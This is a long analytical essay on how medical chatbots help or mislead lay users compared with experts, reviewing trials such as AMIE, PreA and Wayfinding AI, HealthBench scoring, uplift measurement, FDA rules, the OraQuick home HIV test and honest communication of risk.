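A chatbot that answers a user's first message right away has only the facts the user thought to include. If it asks questions first, as a doctor would, it can find out whether a man with a swollen calf has travelled recently before it recommends stretches. In Google's Fitbit trial, chatbots that interviewed people were also more accurate than those that didn't.

People seem willing to answer an AI advisor's questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies by Google researchers in which people asked about their own health. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked several questions before answering to one that answered at once. In the last, 130 US adults tried two chatbots in random order. A standard version of Gemini asked a question in about 10% of its first replies, and a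 chatbot called Wayfinding AI did so in about 96%. Participants found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time.

Users also have to notice the chatbot's questions. In the second study, the chatbot often placed them in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one participant answered them directly. Another took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". The researchers later put the answers in a separate column, so that only the questions appeared in the main conversation. The final study tested this layout with a new model, so it can't separate their effects. It also didn't measure whether anyone chose better care.

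A chatbot can also take a useful history from real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE, a Google system that interviewed 100 patients in Boston by text before an urgent care appointment. Eight weeks after the appointment, doctors established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE had included it among its first seven suggestions in 90% of cases and its first three in 75%. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one, although they clarified or corrected something in three.

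Independent raters judged AMIE's diagnoses and those of the patients' own doctors to be similar in quality. However, the doctors could read AMIE's conversation before the appointment, so the two sets of diagnoses weren't independent. The study also had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it can't show whether the interview improved care.

### Which questions to ask

An AI advisor that simply asks more questions may not help lay users much. In simulated interviews by Mohamed and colleagues, the most accurate model, Kimi K2.5, was right 42% of the time but drew out only 14% of the information in the patient's record. HuatuoGPT, a model built for medicine, drew out 37% but was right 36% of the time. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), another test with simulated patients, found that most models neglected past illnesses and often failed to follow up on unclear answers.

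In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each in three rounds. The models had to request examination findings and test results one at a time. Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69), but the average share obtained across all models fell from 57% in the first round to 26% in the last. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, it remained so about two thirds of the time.

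The two tests may disagree because a single laboratory result can change which type of blood cancer is diagnosed, while much of an ordinary patient's record has little bearing on the diagnosis. Better models may both request more information and reason better, in which case the extra requests wouldn't explain all of their advantage.

A training method can improve the choice of questions, at least with simulated patients. Developers often train a medical chatbot by rewarding it when its final diagnosis is right, but this reward doesn't show which question helped. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PCQC*, compare several questions at the same point in a practice consultation. The model proposes four, and a simulated patient with access to the full record answers all of them, although only one continues the conversation. A second model then estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis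 after each answer. Each question receives credit according to how it compares with the others:

*credit = (probability after this answer − average of the four) ÷ standard deviation of the four*

Suppose the patient has a clot, and its estimated probability after each of four different questions is answered is 30%, 30%, 40% and 60%. The average is 40% and the standard deviation is about 14 points. The last question, perhaps about a recent flight, gets a credit of about 1.4, while the first two get about −0.7 each. Training then makes the model more likely to ask about flights at that point and less likely to ask the first two questions.

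Across four sets of cases, models trained this way were right 63.1% of the time, compared with 58.7% for models rewarded only for the final diagnosis. They also asked fewer questions, about 1.5 per consultation instead of 2.3. The gain varied between sets and was almost zero on one of them. The method has not been shown to help people at home, because the model chose from a list of possible answers and was tested only with simulated patients.

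An AI advisor sometimes lacks facts that only the user can see. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) studied 73 skin cancer patients, with an average age of 72, as they practised dressing a wound. The patients could ask questions of a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated. Of the 160 questions that needed a reply, 42% depended on something beyond the instructions, such as what the patient was holding ("Is this the tape?").

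The researchers later gave the same questions to seven LLMs, which could not see the patient. Giving the models the full procedure and a clinical leaflet reduced their average error rate from 68% to 55%. But the procedure also made six of the seven models more likely to introduce a later step before the patient had finished the current one. Refusing to answer the question about the tape would avoid a mistake but leave the patient stuck, whereas a useful assistant could ask what is printed on the packet.

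**Good questions still take time.** In the study of 130 adults, conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with the standard chatbot. These figures don't show how many ordinary users would give up, because the researchers had asked participants to spend at least three minutes with each. AMIE's completion rate doesn't show this either. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished, but the researchers attribute the losses to technical problems, departures from the protocol and ineligible patients. The AMIE participants were also paid volunteers who used a computer or similar device instead of a phone.

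### A chatbot that briefs the specialist

A chatbot that takes a patient's history and sends its conclusions to a doctor can help the patient without requiring her to judge those conclusions herself. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested this with a chatbot called PreA at two large hospitals in western China. Many patients in China see a hospital specialist without first seeing a general practitioner, so the specialist has no referral letter and only a few minutes to find out what is wrong.

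From February to April 2025, the researchers approached patients in waiting rooms and randomly assigned 2,138 of them to three groups. One group used PreA alone on a phone, another used it with help from a medical assistant, and the third saw the specialist as usual. About a fifth of the participants were relatives or other carers. The final analysis covered 2,069 people and 111 specialists in 24 fields.

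PreA, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, asked about the patient's symptoms and history by voice or text. It then wrote a referral report with the main complaint, medical and family history, up to three possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment, and a short summary. The specialist spent about 15 seconds reading the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation. For patients in the usual-care group, the specialist saw only their age and sex.

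| | PreA alone | PreA with staff help | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 691 | 689 | 689 |
| Left after random assignment | 21 | 24 | 24 |
| Average time with PreA | 3.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | – |
| Average consultation | 3.14 minutes | 3.17 minutes | 4.41 minutes |

Patients who had used PreA alone had consultations 28.7% shorter than those of patients who had usual care. They also rated communication with the doctor as easier, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44. Doctors rated the PreA reports 3.69 for their value in coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the usual reports.

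### Why working alone matters

The comparison between the two PreA groups matters most for lay users. Consultation times were almost identical whether patients used PreA alone or with an assistant beside them, and the published figures imply that any true difference was probably less than 20 seconds. Blinded experts also found no significant difference in the quality of a sample of the reports. If PreA had worked only with an assistant, the hospital would have shifted some of the doctor's work to somebody else, and the result would be little evidence of what patients can do with a chatbot by themselves.

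This is good evidence that patients could operate PreA without help. About 15% of participants had no more than a primary school education, and the reduction in consultation time held across education and income levels. But the assistants offered guidance and technical support, so the trial doesn't show that patients gave as complete a history as they would have given a doctor. The researchers also excluded people who couldn't communicate through a mobile phone.

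Patients did most of the extra work that PreA required. They spent three and a half minutes using it to shorten the consultation by about a minute and a quarter, and doctors used some of the saved time to read its report. This may still be worthwhile, since patients of participating doctors waited about 34 minutes on average and had little else to do. Dropout was no higher with PreA than without it. People at home, with no appointment to follow, might be less willing to spend the time.

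Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that a shorter consultation isn't necessarily better, especially when consultations already lasted less than five minutes. He also argues that almost any structured report would seem more useful than a patient's age and sex alone. Patients knew whether they had used PreA, which could also have affected their ratings. The consultation times are the most reliable result because they come from hospital and platform records.

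The trial didn't measure whether patients received the right diagnosis or came to harm. Where a comparison was possible, the doctors' notes agreed with PreA's report more than nine times out of ten, but the doctors had read the report first. A classifier couldn't reliably tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who hadn't. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors weren't simply copying the AI, but it also means the notes are no evidence that PreA improved the doctors' decisions.

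Before the trial, the researchers trained a version of PreA on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics. In tests with simulated patients, this version did worse than the one they had designed with patients and health workers. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and sometimes failed to ask the patient's age or sex. Developers who want a chatbot to take a better history than a hurried doctor therefore need to do more than train it to imitate such doctors.

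A handover also depends on the doctor reading what the chatbot sends. In the AMIE study, doctors said in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they hadn't had a chance to read the conversation or its summary. Long interviews may make this harder. In *PCP-Bot* (Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used simulated primary care visits, clinicians liked the chatbot's summaries but tended to rate them less relevant when the patient had talked for longer.

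### Putting a scan report into plain language

Trials in which LLMs rewrite medical text in plain language give direct evidence that they can help laypeople understand medical information. Radiologists write reports for other doctors, but many patients now read them online, sometimes before anyone has explained them. An LLM that rewrites a report starts with an expert's findings, so the patient doesn't have to know which symptoms to mention. A radiologist can also check the rewrite against the original.

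*Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* describes a randomised trial that measured people's understanding and anxiety. The researchers asked an LLM, as a patient might, to explain a brain scan report in simple terms. People who received the simplified version understood the report significantly better than those who received the radiologist's version. Writing such a prompt requires no medical knowledge or skill with AI.

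Patients also tend to like the rewritten reports. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, a review of 28 studies, found higher ratings for clarity and greater confidence among patients. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a larger systematic review, covers 38 studies and 12,922 rewritten reports, but only 387 laypeople took part in the evaluations, along with 121 clinicians. Many studies also use readability formulas, which typically measure features such as word and sentence length. These formulas can show that a text is simpler, but they can't detect errors or show that anyone understood it.

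The main risk is that a clearer report may be less accurate. *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool* describes Rads-Lit, which rewrites radiology findings for a reader with about five years of schooling. Its developers compared 79 prompts before choosing one, and two radiologists judged the results accurate 85% of the time. At that rate, a hospital that sent out 1,000 rewritten findings unchecked would send about 150 inaccurate ones. Some of the errors might be trivial, but patients couldn't tell which.

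Rewriting a medical report in simpler language can easily remove its uncertainty. Suppose the man with the swollen calf has an ultrasound scan, and the radiologist writes that a small clot can't be excluded. A version that says the scan found no clot is easier to read, but it might persuade him to skip the second scan he needs. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* lists poorly conveyed uncertainty among the known risks, along with lost detail and changes of meaning.

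A radiologist can catch such errors, but checking takes time, and the 28-study review found that the amount of correction needed varied with the clinical context. Patients who paste a report into a chatbot at home have no radiologist checking the result. Even an accurate rewrite may leave them unsure what to do next, and the developers of Rads-Lit warn that patients could mistake a simplified report for a complete diagnosis. But for patients who already have a follow-up appointment, understanding the report can help them ask better questions.

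### Advice that allows for staying at home

In the German trial, Ada helped mainly by showing people when a patient could stay at home, which ChatGPT rarely did. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, tried to make models less cautious by changing their prompts. They tested ten OpenAI models on 45 real patients' descriptions, running each case ten times with each prompt.

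The more successful of the two new prompts drew on research into how experienced people make quick decisions. With this prompt, the model had to find a typical case that resembled the current one, recall the usual decision, imagine carrying it out, and change it if it wouldn't work. The table compares this prompt with a plain request to classify the case.

| Model | Self-care cases correct | Non-emergency cases needing a doctor correct |
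|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% → 43.8% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| o4-mini | 46.9% → 63.8% | 77.0% → 71.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 16.9% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% → 0% | 71.0% → 73.0% |
| All ten models | 13.4% → 29.8% | 82.5% → 82.0% |

The average suggests a gain in accuracy on self-care cases with almost no loss on others, but the loss was clearer for some models. GPT-4.1 gave 57 more correct answers on self-care cases and 20 fewer on cases that needed a doctor. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the 20 additional wrong answers told a patient to stay at home. GPT-5.2 hardly changed, so developers can't assume that a prompt that corrects one model will correct another.

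The models recognised both emergencies in the set in every run with the plain request, but missed one in about 2% of runs with the new prompt. Two cases are too few to show whether the new prompt is safe. It also makes the model write out an analysis first, which costs more to run and gives the user more to read unless the developer hides it. Kopka and Feufel didn't test the changed advice on users, so they don't know whether it would improve their decisions.

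An interface could also ask users what they plan to do before it shows any advice, then respond to that plan. It could explain why someone who plans to wait until Monday should seek care today, or why someone with a mild cold should stay home instead of going to an emergency department. Asking first may not achieve much by itself, since people in the skin-disease experiments were about equally accurate whether they answered before or after seeing the AI's view. It also adds a step, and people may be more reluctant to change a plan they have just stated.

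## How should helpfulness be measured when users differ in expertise?

Developers should measure how much better people decide with an AI than without it, and report the results for lay users and experts separately. They now mostly rate the AI's answers. The best-known health test that rates answers is HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians from 60 countries.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

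*HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' guide to a public version of the test of that name, describes 5,000 realistic conversations about health. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, more than 48,000 criteria in all, and assigned points to each. The AI being tested writes the next reply, and a second AI decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

*score = points earned ÷ total points from the positive criteria*

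In the guide's worked example, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes says her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor safety | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends asking a healthcare provider about the dose | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
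| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

The sample reply meets all four positive criteria and neither negative one, so it scores 22 out of 22. A reply that covered the same points in language too technical for her would lose only two points and score 91%.

One of HealthBench's seven themes, covering 919 conversations (18.4% of the total), tests whether the AI adjusts its language and depth to a layperson or a health professional, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). A good reply to the man with the swollen calf would explain what a clot is and tell him where to go today, while a reply to his doctor could go straight to the choice of scan. Another 594 conversations test whether the AI notices that important details are missing and asks for them.

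OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for several recent models. HealthBench Hard uses 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses criteria on which physicians strongly agree. HealthBench Professional is a separate test of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot.

| Test (out of 100) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
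| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion and may be less useful. On the main test, a reply loses about 3 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and a reply under 2,000 characters gains points at the same rate.

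Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the score on the professional test, which covers clinicians' tasks, rose by 12.9 points, while the score on the main test rose by 1.8. OpenAI believes that the main test is close to a "noise ceiling", where differences between the best models mean little, and recommends the professional test for tracking further progress. That makes sense if the main test can no longer distinguish between good models. But developers who follow this advice will be working to raise a score for expert use, and the main score doesn't separate lay users from professionals.

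### What a rating leaves out

Ratings can identify an invented fact or a missing referral, but they are less reliable for the answers that matter most to lay users. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged the same reply on the same criterion, and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed most often about whether the AI should have asked for more context (30.0%) and about emergency referrals (25.8%).

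Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Lay users often leave out context, so their conversations may be among the hardest to score. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest was specific to individual cases. Replacing the AI grader with physicians wouldn't solve the problem, because the grader already agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another.

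Physicians' own scores on HealthBench show that a rating can be a poor measure of care. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13 out of 100. They scored 48 when they could use OpenAI's models from April 2025, which scored 49 alone. Few people would conclude that doctors help patients only a quarter as much as a chatbot does. About 39% of the criteria reward completeness, so a doctor who writes "go to the emergency department now" leaves out much that would earn points.

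OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) includes "health decision helpfulness" among the qualities it rates. Physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of doctors compared them with the models' answers. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' on every criterion. Decision helpfulness sounds closer to the right measure, but the ratings reflect how helpful the answers looked to doctors, and no patient made a decision.

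Asking lay readers for ratings instead doesn't fix this. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that participants consistently preferred LLM-written explanations, even though these scored lower on communication measures that experts had developed. Their preferences don't show whether the readers were right about what was clear or whether a tidy layout made the text seem more complete than it was.

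A rater also can't see the user's surroundings, so they may not notice when an answer refers to the wrong object on the table. Those surroundings mattered for many of the questions in the wound-dressing study. Bali and colleagues found that even the best model, given full written guidance, made errors on 39% of the patients' questions. Explicit instructions to avoid the known kinds of error reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

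### What to measure instead

Evaluators should mainly measure uplift, the change in users' accuracy when they have the AI, and report it separately for each group. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that evaluators should compare a service with existing practice and check who bears the consequences of its errors. For lay users, existing practice usually means a search engine, a health website or a telephone helpline, while for doctors it means their normal references and colleagues.

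They also argue that a successful trial with clinicians is evidence only for the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that it tested. The clinicians may have supplied missing facts or caught mistakes, so the result doesn't apply to patients who use the same model alone.

Uplift shows whether a group gained, but a developer who wants to fix a poor result also needs to know how often people follow right and wrong advice. Suppose a group makes the right decision with its usual sources a share *u* of the time, and the AI gives it right advice in a share *p* of conversations. Let *r* be the chance that right advice corrects a person who would otherwise have been wrong, and *w* the chance that wrong advice misleads a person who would otherwise have been right. Then:

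*uplift = p × (1 − u) × r − (1 − p) × u × w*

The first part counts the errors the AI corrects, and the second counts the good decisions it spoils. The formula assumes that the AI is equally likely to be right on cases people find easy and cases they find hard. It also ignores rarer outcomes, such as wrong advice that leads someone to the right decision.

The value of *p* can differ between groups that use the same model, because it depends on what they type. If a group can't tell right advice from wrong, *r* and *w* are equal and the formula reduces to:

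*uplift = r × (p − u)*

Such a group gains from AI advice only if the advice is right more often than the group already is, and would otherwise do better to ignore it.

To measure *r* and *w*, researchers have to record each person's plan before the advice, the advice itself, and the final decision. They also need enough wrong advice. If a model is right 90% of the time, 500 users will see only about 50 wrong answers, and some of those users would have been wrong without the advice. Researchers can include extra cases on which the model fails, as in the skin-disease experiments, but they should use invented patients and tell participants the right answers afterwards.

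The timing of the measurement can also change the result. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students, in which a general GPT-4 chatbot improved their work during practice. When the researchers took the chatbot away, those students did worse than students who had never had it. A version designed for tutoring largely avoided the problem. A patient with a long-term illness faces similar decisions many times, so a study that stops after the first one could miss a loss or gain in skill.

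### An average that hides a loss

In a hypothetical example, a company tests a chatbot with 500 doctors and 500 lay users, and each person decides where one patient should go.

| | Doctors | Lay users |
|---|---|---|
| Right with usual sources (*u*) | 75% | 60% |
| AI gives right advice (*p*) | 90% | 50% |
| Right advice corrects an error (*r*) | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong advice spoils a good decision (*w*) | 20% | 40% |
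| Right with the AI | 87% | 56% |
| Uplift | +12 points | −4 points |

With the AI, the doctors make 435 correct decisions, up from 375, while the lay users make 280, down from 300. The combined total rises from 675 to 715, so the company can truthfully report that its chatbot improved decisions by 4 percentage points.

Lay users do worse because the advice they get is right less often than they are on their own, and they can't tell when to reject it. If experts gain 12 points, lay users lose 4, and 95% of the chatbot's real users are lay people, the average effect is a loss of 3.2 points (0.05 × 12 − 0.95 × 4). The overall figure depends on whom the company recruited, which is a good reason to publish each group's result.

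Separating experts from lay users isn't always enough, because lay users also differ from one another. In the Kenyan business experiment, the average effect was near zero, but the weaker owners did worse. In health studies, researchers could plan to report results separately for people with little schooling, people with no regular doctor and people asking on behalf of somebody else. Testing every possible subgroup would turn up some differences by chance, so researchers should choose a few before they see the data.

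Counting errors equally can hide a further loss. Suppose that, without the AI, the lay users' 200 errors consisted of 20 missed emergencies and 180 unnecessary visits. With the AI, they made 220 errors, of which 45 were missed emergencies and 175 were unnecessary visits. The number of errors rose by 10%. But if a missed emergency is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary visit, total harm rose by about 85%:

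*harm without AI = 20 × 20 + 180 = 580*

*harm with AI = 45 × 20 + 175 = 1,075*

People will disagree about the figure of 20, so a developer can publish the number of errors of each kind. A health service or a patients' group can then apply its own weights.

### How US law separates professionals from patients

US regulation of medical software already depends partly on who receives the advice. In 2016, Congress removed some decision software for professionals from the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

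1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a device such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software when she decides about a patient.

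Software that advises patients fails the third condition, no matter how clear its explanations are. A program that assesses photographs of moles doesn't qualify even if only dermatologists use it, because the FDA counts a photograph as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. A tool that comments on a clinician's notes and gives reasons for its comments, as Penda's does, seems closer to what Congress intended.

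The FDA doesn't check every chatbot that answers health questions. Software for patients is a medical device only if its intended purpose fits the legal definition, and a company that offers a general chatbot may argue that it never intended the product to diagnose anyone. The FDA also says that its existing policies on digital health still apply, and under some of them it chooses not to enforce the rules for devices, including approval before sale, where it considers the risk acceptable.

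Under the fourth condition, a professional's ability to check advice counts as a safeguard. That is reasonable, but professionals may not use that ability, and clinicians in several of the trials handled advice badly. The FDA has also become more permissive about professional software. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that, in a version of the guidance from earlier in January, the agency eased enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health care provider. A doctor who sees one option has less to compare than one who sees several, although she can still examine the patient.

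### Tests for people who will be on their own

Drug regulators deal with lay users more directly. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a prescription medicine over the counter often has to study how ordinary people will use it, as well as show that it works.

Suppose people with stomach ulcers should avoid a particular painkiller. In a label comprehension study, researchers show people the proposed label and ask what somebody with an ulcer should do. In a self-selection study, they ask people, including some with ulcers, whether the medicine is suitable for them personally. In an actual-use study, people take the medicine home, and researchers record how much they use, for how long, and whether they follow the label's instructions on when to stop.

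Each study can reveal errors that the earlier ones miss. A person may pass the first test by understanding the warning about ulcers, but fail the second by assuming that her own stomach pain is only indigestion. Or she may choose correctly and then take too many tablets because the pain is bad.

Developers could adapt all of these studies for chatbots. The first would test whether users can say, after reading an answer, what it tells them to do and how soon. The second would test whether they know which problems, such as crushing chest pain, call for an ambulance rather than a chatbot. The third would record what they do at home with their own symptoms. The comprehension study would be hard to adapt because a medicine has one label, while a chatbot writes a new text for each user. Researchers would have to test a large sample of answers and repeat the work when the model's style changes.

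### The same HIV test in trained and untrained hands

The OraQuick HIV test shows why regulators ask for separate evidence. The user swabs the gums, puts the swab into a vial of liquid and reads the result 20 to 40 minutes later. The FDA approved a version for trained technicians in 2004 and a home version in 2012.

Scientific American's *Over-the-counter OraQuick HIV test* describes how the FDA approached home use in stages. Trained staff ran the test first, and then untrained people used it under observation. The agency also considered whether people could interpret the result and were willing to seek medical follow-up. In a later study, participants could take the kit home and use it alone.

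Sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. The counts for home users come from *In-Home HIV Test Empowers Patients*.

| | Trained staff | Untrained users at home |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.3% | 91.7% (88 of 96) |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.98% (4,902 of 4,903) |

Trained staff missed about one infection in 140, while home users missed one in 12. The home figure is uncertain because only 96 participants were infected, and the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 84% to 96%. The two rates also come from different studies with different people, so lack of training may not explain the whole difference. FDA's *Information regarding the OraQuick In-Home HIV Test* rounds the home sensitivity to 92%, and FDA's *Facts About In-Home HIV Testing* attributes the one-in-12 miss rate to studies of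 untrained consumers.

Home users raised no more false alarms than trained staff, and 4,990 of their 4,999 results (99.8%) were correct. That overall accuracy barely reflects missed infections, because nearly everyone in the study was uninfected. A chatbot that answers mostly minor questions could have a similarly high average and still miss many emergencies.

Another 56 people, 1.1% of those who tried, got no result. An audit that starts with a completed test would miss them, just as a study that scores only finished conversations leaves out people who gave up.

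The FDA approved the home test despite its lower sensitivity. According to POZ, a magazine about HIV, the agency's advisers voted 17 to 0 in favour after a heated discussion of the missed infections. The test came with two booklets and a 24-hour support line. The instructions tell users to confirm a positive result in a medical setting and warn that a negative result may be wrong, especially within three months of a possible exposure.

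### Can trials keep up with the models?

A developer could object that user trials take too long. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant to free users in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. The Oxford researchers published their results about 16 months after they finished collecting data. A company releasing models that quickly would have replaced the tested model before the results of such a trial were published.

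Small, repeated trials address part of this objection. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% in correct decisions, researchers need roughly 390 people in each of two groups. Paying all 780 people the £2.25 that Oxford paid each participant would cost under £2,000, before staff and recruitment fees. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily afford that. Online recruitment is also quick, and researchers can reuse the same procedure for each model.

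A trial of this size would catch a large failure but could easily miss a smaller one. Detecting a 5-point change takes about 1,560 people per group. Researchers can combine several small trials to estimate effects that persist from one model to the next, such as users' difficulty in choosing among suggestions. They would also need to publish every result. If a company ran 20 trials of chatbots that made no difference, about one would show a statistically significant effect by chance, and the company might publicise only that one.

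The cases would also need regular replacement, since a developer could train a model on the old ones. The control group's results would need regular replacement as well, because web search is changing.

Releasing a chatbot in stages can limit harm while evidence comes in. A developer could first let people use it with a clinician watching, as in the AMIE study, then alone on invented cases, then at home. The HIV test took eight years to go from technicians to the home, but a chatbot could go through similar stages in weeks. Success with clinicians watching wouldn't show that people can manage alone, so a developer can't skip the later stages. If the developer chooses at random which users get the new version first, it can also compare their decisions with those of people still waiting.

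A trial of 1,000 chatbot users can miss rare harms. Even if none of them comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Only monitoring after release covers enough people to find harms this rare.

OpenAI already does some monitoring, and reports that in automated checks of health conversations, the share of responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell 71% in two months. Such checks are useful for noticing when a new model has started making things up. However, the company gives only the relative change, so readers can't tell how many faulty answers remain. The checks also cover only what ChatGPT wrote, not what users did next, such as whether a man with a swollen calf went to a doctor that evening.

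A developer could ask a random sample of consenting users what they plan to do before they see the answer, then contact them a week later to find out what happened. Some would agree to share medical records, as patients did in the Portuguese study of Ada. Many wouldn't reply, perhaps including some of those who fared worst, so this monitoring works better as a supplement to randomised trials than as a replacement.

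### What people lose when a tool is withheld

Delaying access to chatbots also harms people, because someone who has no doctor, or cannot afford to see one, may have nobody else to ask on a Friday evening. A regulator who counts only the harm that chatbots cause will overlook this.

This argument was sound for the home HIV test. POZ quotes an FDA official who expected a net benefit to public health, even with the lower sensitivity. A rough calculation supports that view. Each infected person who would otherwise have gone untested adds, on average, 0.917 detected infections. Each infected person who uses the home test instead of going to a clinic reduces detected infections by an average of 0.993 − 0.917, or about 0.076. The home test would therefore find fewer infections only if more than 12 infected people switched from clinics for each one who would otherwise have gone untested. This assumes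 that people act on their results and that those who switched don't test again.

Chatbots involve the same trade-off between people who gain access to advice and people who give up something better. But the HIV calculation works because the home test finds most infections and many people would otherwise not have been tested. People without a doctor can usually search the web, and the Oxford trial found that chatbot users were no better at choosing care than people who used their usual sources. Until a trial shows that chatbots help more than searching, nobody can say how much, if anything, these people would lose by waiting for one.

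A trial of a medical chatbot would have to include the different groups of people who use it. The chatbot might help people who have no doctor and harm people who use it to put off seeing the one they have, and an average over both groups would not show its effect on either. Mukundan and colleagues propose that regulators limit reliance on an AI system to the tasks, populations and model versions that the evidence covers. Under that approach, a developer whose chatbot explained scan reports well but misjudged chest pain could keep offering the explanations and send anyone with chest pain to an emergency line.

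## What does honesty require when the reader cannot check the answer?

Honesty towards lay users requires an answer that is true and that they are likely to understand correctly. They mostly can't correct for a vague or overconfident answer, as a doctor often can, so they act on whatever it leads them to believe.

Suppose the man with the swollen calf and his doctor each describe the case to a chatbot, and the model estimates a 15% chance of a clot. Both receive the same answer: "A clot is unlikely, but only a scan can rule it out." The doctor knows that "unlikely" can still mean a chance worth checking, so she orders the scan. The man takes "unlikely" to mean about one chance in fifty. He has read so many similar cautions that he skips over the part about the scan, and he waits until Monday.

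By one standard of honesty, the chatbot did nothing wrong, because its statement was true and matched the model's confidence. The other standard asks whether the reader ends up with an accurate belief, and by that standard the sentence worked for the doctor and failed the man. A reader's error has two parts:

*reader's error = (reader's estimate − model's estimate) + (model's estimate − true chance)*

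If the true chance is 15%, the man's error is (2 − 15) + (15 − 15) = −13 points, and all of it comes from communication. The first standard covers only whether the model reports its own estimate faithfully.

No wording meets the second standard for every reader, and the standard could seem to permit exaggeration. If a user halves every risk she reads because she thinks chatbots are overcautious, a chatbot could give her the right belief about a 15% chance by claiming it is 30%. That would be a lie, and it would mislead the doctor. A sensible combination uses the first standard to limit what a model may state and the second to choose among true statements. "About 15 in 100 people with these symptoms have a clot, and a clot can kill, so get a scan today" meets both standards.

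Developers' published principles go somewhat beyond the first standard. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models rules out lies and false impressions deliberately created through technically true statements or selective framing. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec treat deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a form of lying. Under both documents, models should also express uncertainty. But these rules against deception depend on intent, and the reply about the clot breaks neither, since the model hid nothing and did not try to mislead. Under the constitution, Claude should also volunteer information that a user would want, which comes closer to covering the man's case.

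### What people read into an answer

People are poor at telling how sure a model is from the explanation it gives. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 US adults, most of whom lacked expertise in the subjects. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer, which chatbot users don't normally see.

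One way to measure how well a person or model separates right answers from wrong ones is to pick one of each at random and check which received the higher confidence. Guessing would rank the right answer higher 50% of the time. The models' own probabilities did so 75% to 78% of the time, but readers' estimates did so only 59% to 60%. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

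Readers also thought the answers to the exam questions were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time and PaLM 2 50%, so a reader who knew roughly how well chatbots usually perform would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

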